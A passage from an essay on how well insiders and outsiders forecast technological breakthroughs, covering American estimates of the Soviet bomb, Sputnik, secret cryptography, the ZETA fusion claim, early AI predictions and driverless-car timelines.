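| Newcomb, 1901 and 1903: no man-carrying machine from known materials and engines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *New York Times*, October 1903: one to ten million years | Only in jest | Yes | Not as a number | Yes |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: not for fifty years | Unclear | No | Perhaps for a few weeks | Yes |
| *Scientific American*, January 1906: the long flights are a fable | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
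| Rutherford, 1933: power from the atom is moonshine | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Only without his qualification |
| Fermi, 1939: a remote possibility | No, 10% | No | Yes | One case cannot show it |
| Hahn, 1945: not for another twenty years | Fairly | No | Yes | Yes |

Newcomb's forecast is the only one in the table that fully passes. At about the same time, George Melville, the chief engineer of the US Navy, also dismissed flying machines, in the *North American Review*. The 1906 *Scientific American* article nearly passes, but it concerned a machine that already existed.

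Newcomb could have read about Langley's model and the gliders, and the magazine corrected itself by writing letters, so neither went wrong for lack of inside information. Wright and Fermi, whom Yudkowsky and Ord quote as the future inventors, provide the weakest evidence of overconfidence. Hahn and Heisenberg best fit the argument about peak knowledge, but they spoke in private and after the fact, so their remarks were not a published forecast that anyone could have relied on.

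## Secret programmes as outsiders saw them

The Wrights flew beside a tram line, and the physicists at Farm Hall could have worked out the critical mass themselves, but outsiders have much less to go on when a government deliberately hides a programme. They can still reason from traces, such as what the programme buys or what its scientists stop publishing. In several cases they learned a great deal this way, though they seldom learned when the programme would succeed.

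### The American estimates of the Soviet bomb

In October 1946 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would produce its first atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the estimates grew more precise and less accurate as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) revised them. In December 1947 the analysts doubted that the bomb could be ready before 1953 and thought it almost certainly impossible before 1951. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable. A CIA memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), described the earlier date as only "remotely possible".

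Soviet scientists exploded their first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The analysts had repeated their two dates on 24 August, which Steury takes to be the last time. But *The CIA under Harry Truman* (CIA, 1994) reprints a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test, that gives the same dates. By then, American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and other parts of the government were analysing it.

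The most probable date was five years after July 1948 and the earliest was two years after, but the bomb came in fourteen months. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was only a few months, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the documents for the National Security Archive. Hillenkoetter was counting from the earliest date, mid-1950, which was still about ten months too late. Senator Eugene Milliken called the estimate "a very bad mis-estimate". The memorandum put no number on "remotely possible", so nobody can tell whether its writers would have given the early date one chance in ten, Fermi's figure, or one in a thousand.

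### How the analysts reached 1953

Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project. They had partial access to the Soviet programme and had hoped to follow its progress through scientific papers, but Soviet security soon closed that source. They relied instead on how long the Americans had taken to build a bomb and how much uranium the Soviet Union could get, both of which they thought they could measure.

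In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, the stage the United States had reached with Fermi's reactor in December 1942. The United States tested its first bomb 957 days after reaching that stage. Counting 957 days from the date of the report gives 13 January 1950, and the analysts named January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit".

The analysts had the wrong starting date for the first Soviet reactor. Lowenhaupt, who was one of them, reports in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that it began running in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946, and recalls that their guesses ran six months late. The United States had taken 957 days to go from its first reactor to its first bomb test. Counting the same interval from Christmas Day 1946 gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual Soviet test.

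Steury argues that American experience was not a valid guide to Soviet progress. It made no allowance for espionage, captured German scientists, what the Americans had published after the war, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Yet an analyst who had known the date of one event in Moscow and trusted the American timetable would have forecast the test almost exactly. Some of that agreement must be luck, with Soviet advantages and Soviet shortages happening to cancel out.

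The analysts instead added years to the timetable because of uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. Western governments had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted the export of equipment. The British Joint Intelligence Committee based its forecast mainly on the same shortage, but expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951, two and a half years before the CIA's most probable date. The shortage was a reason to expect delay, but evidently not enough to estimate how long the delay would be.

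### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts received early evidence that the Soviets had more uranium than this. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told Americans in Berlin that his plant had started making metallic calcium for shipment east. By mid-January other sources had established that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a very high purity. Chemists can use calcium that pure to extract uranium metal fit for a reactor. American firms made three to five tons of calcium a year for all non-atomic uses.

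The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 report, the analysts recognized that this looked like the supply for two large reactors. But they objected that a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore", and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly. They could equally have concluded that their ore estimates were too low. Those estimates came from pre-war geological surveys, and by 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

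Burr writes that the CIA's estimators failed to consider the calcium data, and Steury writes that they paid it little attention. In Lowenhaupt's less damning account, the analysts used the data in the 1948 and 1949 estimates as fast as they could collate it, but it always conflicted with the ore figures. In mid-1949 the stockpile of distilled calcium was enough to produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts compromised by assuming one large reactor. Lowenhaupt blames hubris, saying it had not occurred to the analysts that the Soviets might know what they were doing. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data were uneasy with reports from secret agents. Both explanations are more consistent with analysts giving the calcium data too little weight than with their ignoring it.

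The purchase orders also contained a clue to when the Soviet reactor started. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld purity requirements for calcium based on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with much more realistic ones. At the time, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues attributed the change to a smaller experiment. He later understood that the Soviets could revise the requirements because their reactor was running. An outsider could in principle have dated the reactor from this change, but only by taking seriously the possibility that it already existed.

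Some of the secret information was misleading. In a 1948 memorandum, Hillenkoetter passed on a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. In July 1949 the State Department official Gordon Arneson wrote that analysts at last had positive intelligence instead of educated guesses, because they had proof of a large Soviet effort to make heavy water. The Soviet reactors would need either heavy water or graphite to slow their neutrons. Arneson wrote that if the Soviets were using heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. He added that there were not even low-grade rumours of suitable graphite, though he would not rule it out.

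The Soviets had chosen graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* cites a Russian history in which Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, told Stalin in 1946 that they chose it because it was quicker. The analysts were therefore surest about a route that the Soviets were not taking to their first bomb. The analysts also knew every important American secret, but not how many of those secrets the Soviets had. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, but in July 1950 the CIA still believed that they had gained nothing from it.

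### A filter paper over the Pacific

The United States did not rely on the forecast alone. In 1947 it began building a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, and by the spring of 1949 Air Force weather planes were routinely carrying paper filters to catch radioactive dust. Northrup and Rock, two participants, report that on 3 September a filter from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 counts a minute, above the alarm threshold of 50. All 111 earlier alarms had natural causes. A chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing still gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and 1953 as the most likely.

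The Air Force flew 92 special missions in the next two weeks and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Hillenkoetter gave Truman a first, guarded report on 9 September, according to the History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*. Meanwhile, on the advice of a panel appointed that spring, a defence research board ordered an end to spending on detection research. The board's chairman had to be persuaded to reverse the order. Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

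Burr writes that Stalin and his colleagues were probably stunned too. They had meant to keep the bomb secret and did not know that the Americans had a secret programme that could detect it.

### Sputnik, announced in advance

The first artificial satellite surprised the public even though both superpowers had said they would launch one. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would put a satellite into orbit during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. Within a week the Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov told reporters in Copenhagen that his country would do the same and that he thought it possible within two years. In June 1957 the Soviet magazine *Radio* published the frequencies on which amateurs would be able to hear the satellite. In August Moscow announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, which meant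 it had a rocket with roughly the power needed to launch a satellite.

American officials had been told more. NSC 5520, a May 1955 policy paper for the National Security Council, warned that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. In March 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October.

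Eisenhower said at a press conference five days later that the satellite had not increased his worries about national security by one iota. Much of the press and Congress were alarmed. The Senate held hearings on American missile and satellite programmes, and in 1958 Congress created a civilian space agency, NASA, and voted large sums for scientific education.

Secret intelligence explains only part of this difference. The Soviets kept their engineers' names and the design of their rocket secret, but they announced their intention to launch a satellite, the approximate date and the radio frequencies. A newspaper reader who believed these announcements would have expected a launch at about the right time. Most Americans discounted the announcements, as the Dayton editors had done with their own readers' reports of the Wrights. Even officials who expected a satellite did not expect it to weigh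 84 kilograms, more than eight times as much as the one the Americans were planning.

The case also makes Richard Woolley's "utter bilge" remark look worse. When he made it in January 1956, both governments had already announced their satellite plans, so he needed no secret information to take space flight seriously.

### Encryption without a shared secret

A mathematical discovery can leave no trace for outsiders to see. Until the 1970s cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key, delivered safely, before they could exchange secret messages. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalled in a history written in 1987 that he had assumed this too, until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Under the scheme proposed there, the person receiving a telephone call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper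 heard only the noise and the caller needed no secret. In January 1970 Ellis showed that written messages could in principle be protected in a similar way, but he could not find a practical method.

Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in November 1973. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. The sender turns a message, written as a number m, into

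c = mⁿ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. With the tiny primes 3 and 5, n is 15. To send the number 2, the sender computes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and transmits the remainder on division by 15, which is 8. The receiver uses the primes to find an exponent that reverses the step. Here it is 7, because 15 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1)(5 − 1). The remainder of 8⁷ on division by 15 is 2, the original message. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the message from n and c alone.

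In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. They publicly choose a prime p and a number g. Each picks a secret exponent, a or b, and sends the other gᵃ mod p or gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number they receive to their own exponent, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p, which an eavesdropper cannot easily calculate.

The GCHQ mathematicians published none of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who were at Stanford and had no access to the GCHQ work, published the key-agreement method in *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then devised RSA, which *Scientific American* described in August 1977. RSA is Cocks's method, except that the receiver may choose the sender's exponent freely. GCHQ disclosed its own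 work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

An academic cryptographer in 1975 could not have inferred that Cocks's method existed. GCHQ had bought nothing unusual, had built no product from the method, and had no earlier series of published papers that could have stopped suddenly. But researchers working openly caught up within four years, using mathematics that had long been in print. For the next twenty years, GCHQ kept secret only that it had been first.

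There is little sign that outsiders wrongly predicted when any of this would happen. When Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, submitted a paper on a related idea in 1975, a referee objected that it was outside the main stream of cryptographic thinking. Few of his colleagues had asked how far off such encryption was. Like X-rays in Clarke's list, it could surprise the profession even though nobody there had publicly ruled it out.

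GCHQ's mathematicians knew from inside information what was possible, but they also did not foresee what their discovery would be used for or how important it would become. In a 1976 paper Williamson admitted to doubts about the whole theory, and the agency put it to little use. Commercial computer networks later came to depend on it.

### A defence that outsiders mistook for a trap

Another secret from the same years did leave a trace, which outsiders misread. In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, had advised on the design. DES scrambles data in sixteen rounds, using eight fixed tables of numbers, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen the tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had built in a hidden weakness.

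In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking such ciphers. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the outputs differ. Some output differences occur more often than others, and the attacker can use their frequencies to work out parts of the key. The method broke several ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 2⁴⁷ messages chosen by the attacker, which made it impractical. Small changes to the tables would have made DES much weaker.

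Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the designers had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the method, which worked against many other ciphers. The critics had correctly inferred from the unexplained tables that somebody knew something they did not, but they had guessed wrong about what it was. They were right to object publicly that the key was too short, and they needed no secret knowledge to see this.

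### Inferences that worked

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, correctly inferred from a lack of publications that secret nuclear work was under way abroad. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron, and had reported it in an American journal. Early in 1942 Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he saw that the leading Western physicists, who had published on fission constantly in 1939 and 1940, had stopped. In April he wrote to Stalin, citing this silence as evidence of the secret work.

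Flyorov was right to suspect a secret programme when fission papers stopped appearing. American physicists had been withholding them since 1940. But the war could also have explained the silence, since many physicists had left their own subjects to work on radar. Suppose, with invented figures, that silence was certain if there was a secret programme and had a one in five chance of occurring if there was not. The silence would then have multiplied Flyorov's odds that a programme existed by five. He could infer almost nothing from it about when a bomb would be ready. The Soviet government had also received reports of British atomic research from its spies in 1941, and the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), does not treat Flyorov's letter as the only reason the government restarted its own research.

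Two years later American security officers made the opposite mistake and suspected a leak where there was none. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made of uranium-235 separated from ordinary uranium. Army counter-intelligence agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell. They learned that Campbell had suggested the plot and supplied the physics, which he had taken from material published before wartime secrecy began. In January 1940, for example, *Reviews of Modern Physics* had published Louis Turner's long survey of work on fission.

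The bomb in Cartmill's story would not have worked as he described it, and he set the plot on another planet and gave no date. Still, he and Campbell show that any attentive reader could learn the principle of the bomb, and that less of the secret was still secret than the agents had thought. But a forecaster would have needed to know how large the factories in Tennessee and Washington State were and how far the work had gone, and a reader could not find either in a library.

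In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to infer what material was in the new hydrogen bombs. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the US Air Force, where colleagues who knew the answer would not tell him. He compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely metals and found that one company's, the Lithium Corporation of America's, had risen sharply. He circulated a memorandum naming lithium, and RAND withdrew it within days and destroyed the copies.

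Joseph Newhard reconstructed the exercise in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014) by examining share prices around the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, in which the United States exploded a bomb fuelled by a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Lithium Corporation shares were up 48% within three weeks, ended the month up 28% and finished the year up 461%, while other candidate companies and the market as a whole did much less well. Newhard's result supports Alchian's, but Newhard knew the answer when he began, and a single company's shares can jump for many reasons. Most of the year's rise also came after March, when orders and ordinary business news may have counted for more than the test. Even the bomb's designers underestimated the explosion, which was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted because they had not allowed for a reaction in the more common form of lithium.

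American and British intelligence later became very good at this sort of reasoning. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how British analysts in 1951 located a group of German biophysicists working in the Soviet Union. Censors had cut so much from the Germans' letters home that little but the weather remained. The analysts compared the weather in about a dozen letters with Soviet weather charts, and only one stretch of the Urals matched them all. One of the Germans had mentioned a five-hour train journey followed by two hours on a bus, so the analysts used railway timetables to narrow the location to the area around Kyshtym, where the Soviets had made the plutonium for their first bomb. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* (Bukharin, 2004) notes that the Soviet government had left its nuclear cities off the maps.

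Flyorov inferred that a programme existed, Alchian inferred a material, and the British analysts inferred a location. Such facts do not change while evidence accumulates. The date of a breakthrough depends on work not yet done, so evidence of past work helps predict it only if analysts also assume how fast the project members will work. The CIA's analysts made such an assumption explicitly, and it worked well enough until they adjusted it for an ore shortage that was less severe than they believed.

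### How long the secrets lasted

The disclosure lag depends heavily on the physical traces a breakthrough leaves. A nuclear explosion puts debris into the atmosphere and a satellite's signal can be picked up by radio, but a theorem can be kept hidden. The degree of secrecy matters less than one might expect, since the Wrights waited 4.6 years to convince the last French sceptics. The lags in the table are probably shorter than is typical of secret work, because the table cannot include breakthroughs that governments are still hiding.

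| Breakthrough | When outsiders learned of it | Lag | Who was surprised | Who was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 29 August 1949 | Truman's announcement, 23 September 1949 | 25 days | The CIA's analysts, Congress and the public | No outside group on record, though the Air Force had prepared to detect a test |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Soviet announcement and radio signals | Hours | Most of the public and the press | Officials who had read the March 1957 estimate, and anyone who believed the Soviet announcements |
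| A working method of public-key encryption, November 1973 | Open reinvention as RSA, August 1977 | 3.7 years | Academic cryptographers | GCHQ |
| GCHQ's priority in public-key encryption, November 1973 | GCHQ's disclosure, December 1997 | 24.1 years | Nearly everyone outside the agencies | GCHQ and those it had told |
| Differential cryptanalysis, known to IBM by 1974 | Biham and Shamir's publication, 1990 | About 16 years | Academic cryptographers, although some had suspected hidden knowledge | IBM's design team and the NSA |

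## Insiders who expected breakthroughs that did not arrive on time

GCHQ's mathematicians and IBM's cipher designers knew things that outsiders could not have known. But such people cannot always foresee what their projects will achieve next, so an outsider can't count on getting a reliable date by asking them. Insiders in several fields have predicted when a breakthrough would come, often with great confidence, and many of those dates have passed without it.

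### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon addressed a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. He, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had recently written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and few people knew more about getting computers to reason. In the published address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about them.

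The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) show how little evidence Simon had. He warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could handle "the rudiments of chess". Simon had a finished result in theorem-proving, but in chess he was extrapolating from programs at a beginner's level.

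IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, more than 29 years after the deadline. On Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a reader of the early articles about the program remembers laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess". Hindsight may have shaped this memory, but the reason is a good one. Judging how far the program had to go took knowledge of championship chess, which access to the program did not provide.

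Simon never conceded the point. When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed him in 1998 to ask where he had published the chess prediction, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He may have been judging them as Clarke judged the astronomers, by whether something was possible rather than when it happened.

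Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-movers or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other work. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do therefore still stands as a forecast, and it was plainly false in 1980.

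Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that he was "convinced" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that meant by 1997 at the latest. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted him making a bolder forecast, that a machine would match an average human in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and credited the laboratory's robot with abilities it did not have, so the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

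### How many researchers agreed with Simon and Minsky

Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. Some of the field's founders thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades, but they did not persuade most other people. The great majority of early papers gave no date, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than optimists to put a forecast in writing. A database of 65 published AI predictions that he examined includes only five by the earliest AI scientists.

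The first survey he could find dates from 1972. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, working in or close to the field, said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Latest date implied | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | None | 42% |

Simon and Minsky therefore held a minority view by 1972, though not a rare one. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how sure they were, so we can't tell from the survey whether the 27% were as confident as Minsky. Some of them may have been more optimistic in the 1960s.

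Some prominent people had doubts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, debated Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, and was not persuaded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report that the methods of the time would not lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser had expected to find the report weak, but judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had gone.

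### The neutrons from ZETA

The best-placed man in British fusion research was wrong about a result he thought his laboratory had already achieved. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. Physicists at Harwell, Britain's main atomic laboratory, were trying to produce it in ZETA, a ring-shaped metal chamber filled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They drove a current of up to 200,000 amperes around the ring, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the gas into a narrow channel and heated it. On 30 August 1957 they detected large numbers of neutrons, which deuterium nuclei give off when they fuse.

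Neutrons alone did not prove success, because two kinds of fusion can produce them. In a hot enough gas, nuclei moving at random fuse when they collide, and a power station would need this kind of fusion. But an electric field inside the gas can also accelerate a few nuclei enough to fuse while the rest stay too cool. This second kind always takes more energy than it yields, as Rutherford's proton beams did.

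John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, had followed the fusion work for a decade. According to *Fusion research in the UK 1945–1960*, he sought out Peter Thonemann, who later led the ZETA team, in December 1947 and visited his laboratory on Saturday mornings from the autumn of 1949. At a press conference on 24 January 1958, Cockcroft first said that nobody had definitely proved where the neutrons came from. After reporters kept asking, he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from the hot gas, according to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018). Time's *Toward H-Power* reported that Thonemann did not want to commit himself.

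Other people soon left out the remaining 10% of doubt. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in Austin's *Captain First Officer*, congratulated the scientists on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction". Four days after the press conference, a member of Parliament asked for a simple explanation of "the successful experiment at Harwell" (Hansard, 1958).

Lyman Spitzer, who founded the American fusion programme at Princeton, published his doubts in the same issue of *Nature*. The reported temperature conflicted with theory, and he suggested that "some unknown mechanism" was involved. Spitzer had visited Harwell, so he had partial access. Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, had only the published paper, and he dismissed the result more rudely.

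Basil Rose, another Harwell physicist, settled the question in February and March. If the nuclei were moving at random, reversing the current should have made no difference to the neutrons. Rose found that the neutrons favoured one direction, which reversed with the current, so electric fields in the unstable gas were driving the nuclei. Harwell withdrew the claim on 16 May, 112 days after the press conference.

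One wrong forecast at 90% does not show that Cockcroft was overconfident, just as a single outcome could not show whether Fermi's 10% was sound. Alan Gibson, who worked on ZETA, called Cockcroft's figure "a reasonable, honest estimate" in an interview reported in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* (Pease, 2008). Cockcroft had all the access he could want, but he lacked one measurement when he gave the figure. Nobody had yet done Rose's test, although the detector Rose used was in the same building as ZETA.

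False claims of fusion came before and after ZETA. In 1951 Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved fusion, but Inference reports that the results were fraudulent. In 1989 two chemists in Utah claimed to have produced fusion at room temperature. At the time, Deseret News' *Fusion claims have been made before* reminded readers of ZETA, and other laboratories soon failed to reproduce the Utah result.

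An equally surprising claim turned out to be true. In 1968 Artsimovich reported that a Soviet machine, the T-3 tokamak, had held gas at ten million degrees for 20 thousandths of a second. Spitzer, who had been right to doubt the ZETA claim, doubted this one too. The Soviets invited a British team to measure the temperature with its own laser equipment, and the British confirmed the result in 1969. An outsider therefore could not have relied on Spitzer's scepticism either, and would have had to wait for a better measurement in both cases.

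### Fusion power in twenty years

Cockcroft also estimated how long fusion would take to supply electricity. Time quotes him as saying that it could not possibly take less than ten years and might take fifty, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. Pease says most newspapers printed twenty years. India had no fusion machine, but Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy programme, had given a similar figure at a United Nations conference in 1955, when he predicted controlled fusion within two decades.

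Later forecasts were also wrong. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* includes an extract from February 1968 in which the fusion researcher David J. Rose expected full-scale development to start within five years and power to reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. His latest date was therefore 2003, and the fifty years that Cockcroft thought possible ended in 2008, but no fusion plant has yet supplied a grid. Turchi (2022) recalls in *Fusion power’s future* that a reactor was expected in ten years when the research programmes were ten years old, and in twenty years when they were twenty.

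Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, fitted a curve to the number of years to fusion mentioned in 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They estimated that researchers thought fusion was 19.3 years away around 1993, 28.3 around 2003, 27.8 around 2013 and 17.8 around 2023, which implies arrival in about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date slipped by almost three decades between 1993 and 2013 and then stopped slipping, which is some evidence of real progress. The data are rough because they include papers that merely repeated the joke about fusion always being decades away.

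### Cars without drivers

Companies developing driverless cars had an advantage that Simon lacked, because their machines already did a version of the job. In October 2015 Google sent a blind man through Austin, Texas, in a car with nobody else aboard. The companies also knew how often their test cars failed, which outsiders mostly did not. They still set dates they could not keep:

| Who, and when | Forecast | What happened |
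|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels, in large numbers, for ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless-car developer, Argo AI, in October 2022 |
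| General Motors, November 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who had worked on automated driving for decades, warned in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves anywhere were still decades away. His forecast has held up much better than the companies' forecasts. It did not rule out driverless taxis in limited areas, which came sooner. By the spring of 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in parts of several American cities, and it opened in Miami in January 2026. The companies' insiders were right that such a service was possible, but wrong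 about how soon it would come and even more wrong about how fast it would grow.

### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines that would put reactive molecules in position one at a time and so could build almost any structure, including copies of themselves. In 1995, *Wired* magazine printed five researchers' predicted dates for the first assembler. They ranged from 2000 to 2025, and Drexler's was 2015. Yudkowsky, at about twenty, expected this kind of nanotechnology by 2010, but nobody has built an assembler.

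In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name by positioning 35 xenon atoms. This showed that people could place single atoms, but the process was slow and used chemically inert atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's kind of manufacturing might become. Nanotechnology is the weakest of the four cases against insiders, because no project was close enough to building an assembler to have insiders. Drexler knew his own designs better than anyone, but they were only calculations, and outsiders could read them because he had published them.

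### Why access did not produce good dates

A working demonstration can be far from a reliable product. Suppose a driverless car fails once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete a ten-mile demonstration without failing about 99% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99, but an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year will see it fail about once a month.

Proving that the car is safe takes much longer. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had a fatal crash with probability p in each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives

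n ≈ 3/p

or about 300 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a fatal crash before a statistician could say with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need nearly fourteen years. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published a calculation of this kind in 2016, a few months before Ford announced a service within five.

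Early AI researchers also thought that a successful demonstration meant most of the work was done. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist quoted by Muehlhauser, found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he arrived as a student in 1974. By his account, the problems looked harder a few years later, and "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that".

The need for funding encouraged insiders to exaggerate. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran that laboratory, told *Fortune* that when funding was scarce AI researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Carmakers announced their dates to investors as well as customers. Funders can also punish broken promises. After a critical report in 1973, the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that human-level AI might take anywhere from five to 500 years, and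 in 1984 senior researchers publicly warned their colleagues against overselling. Insiders are therefore not always optimistic, and those in a field that has recently lost its funding may be more cautious than those in a field trying to attract it.

Even without pressure from funders, a project's members may be unusually optimistic because optimistic people chose to join. Suppose ten equally competent researchers estimate how long a technology will take, and their answers are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years. The average is 55. If only the two most optimistic think the project is worth joining, its members will expect success in 15 years on average. They will then learn more about the technology than the other eight, so the people who know the most about it will also be those who were most optimistic before they joined.

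Some obstacles were unknown even to insiders. The ZETA team had built its machine to suppress the instabilities that had wrecked earlier experiments, and then ran into smaller and faster ones that nobody had yet observed. The failure of imagination that Clarke described can therefore make forecasts too optimistic, as when the fusion forecasters did not allow for unknown difficulties, as well as too pessimistic, as when Comte did not allow for an unknown instrument.

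### Enthusiasm and finished results

A defender of the argument from past surprises can reply that these insiders were enthusiastic but had no finished result. Yudkowsky's point was that Fermi stopped doubting once the reactor was nearly complete. Simon had nothing like a champion chess program and Drexler had no assembler, so their failed forecasts show little about people who have almost finished.

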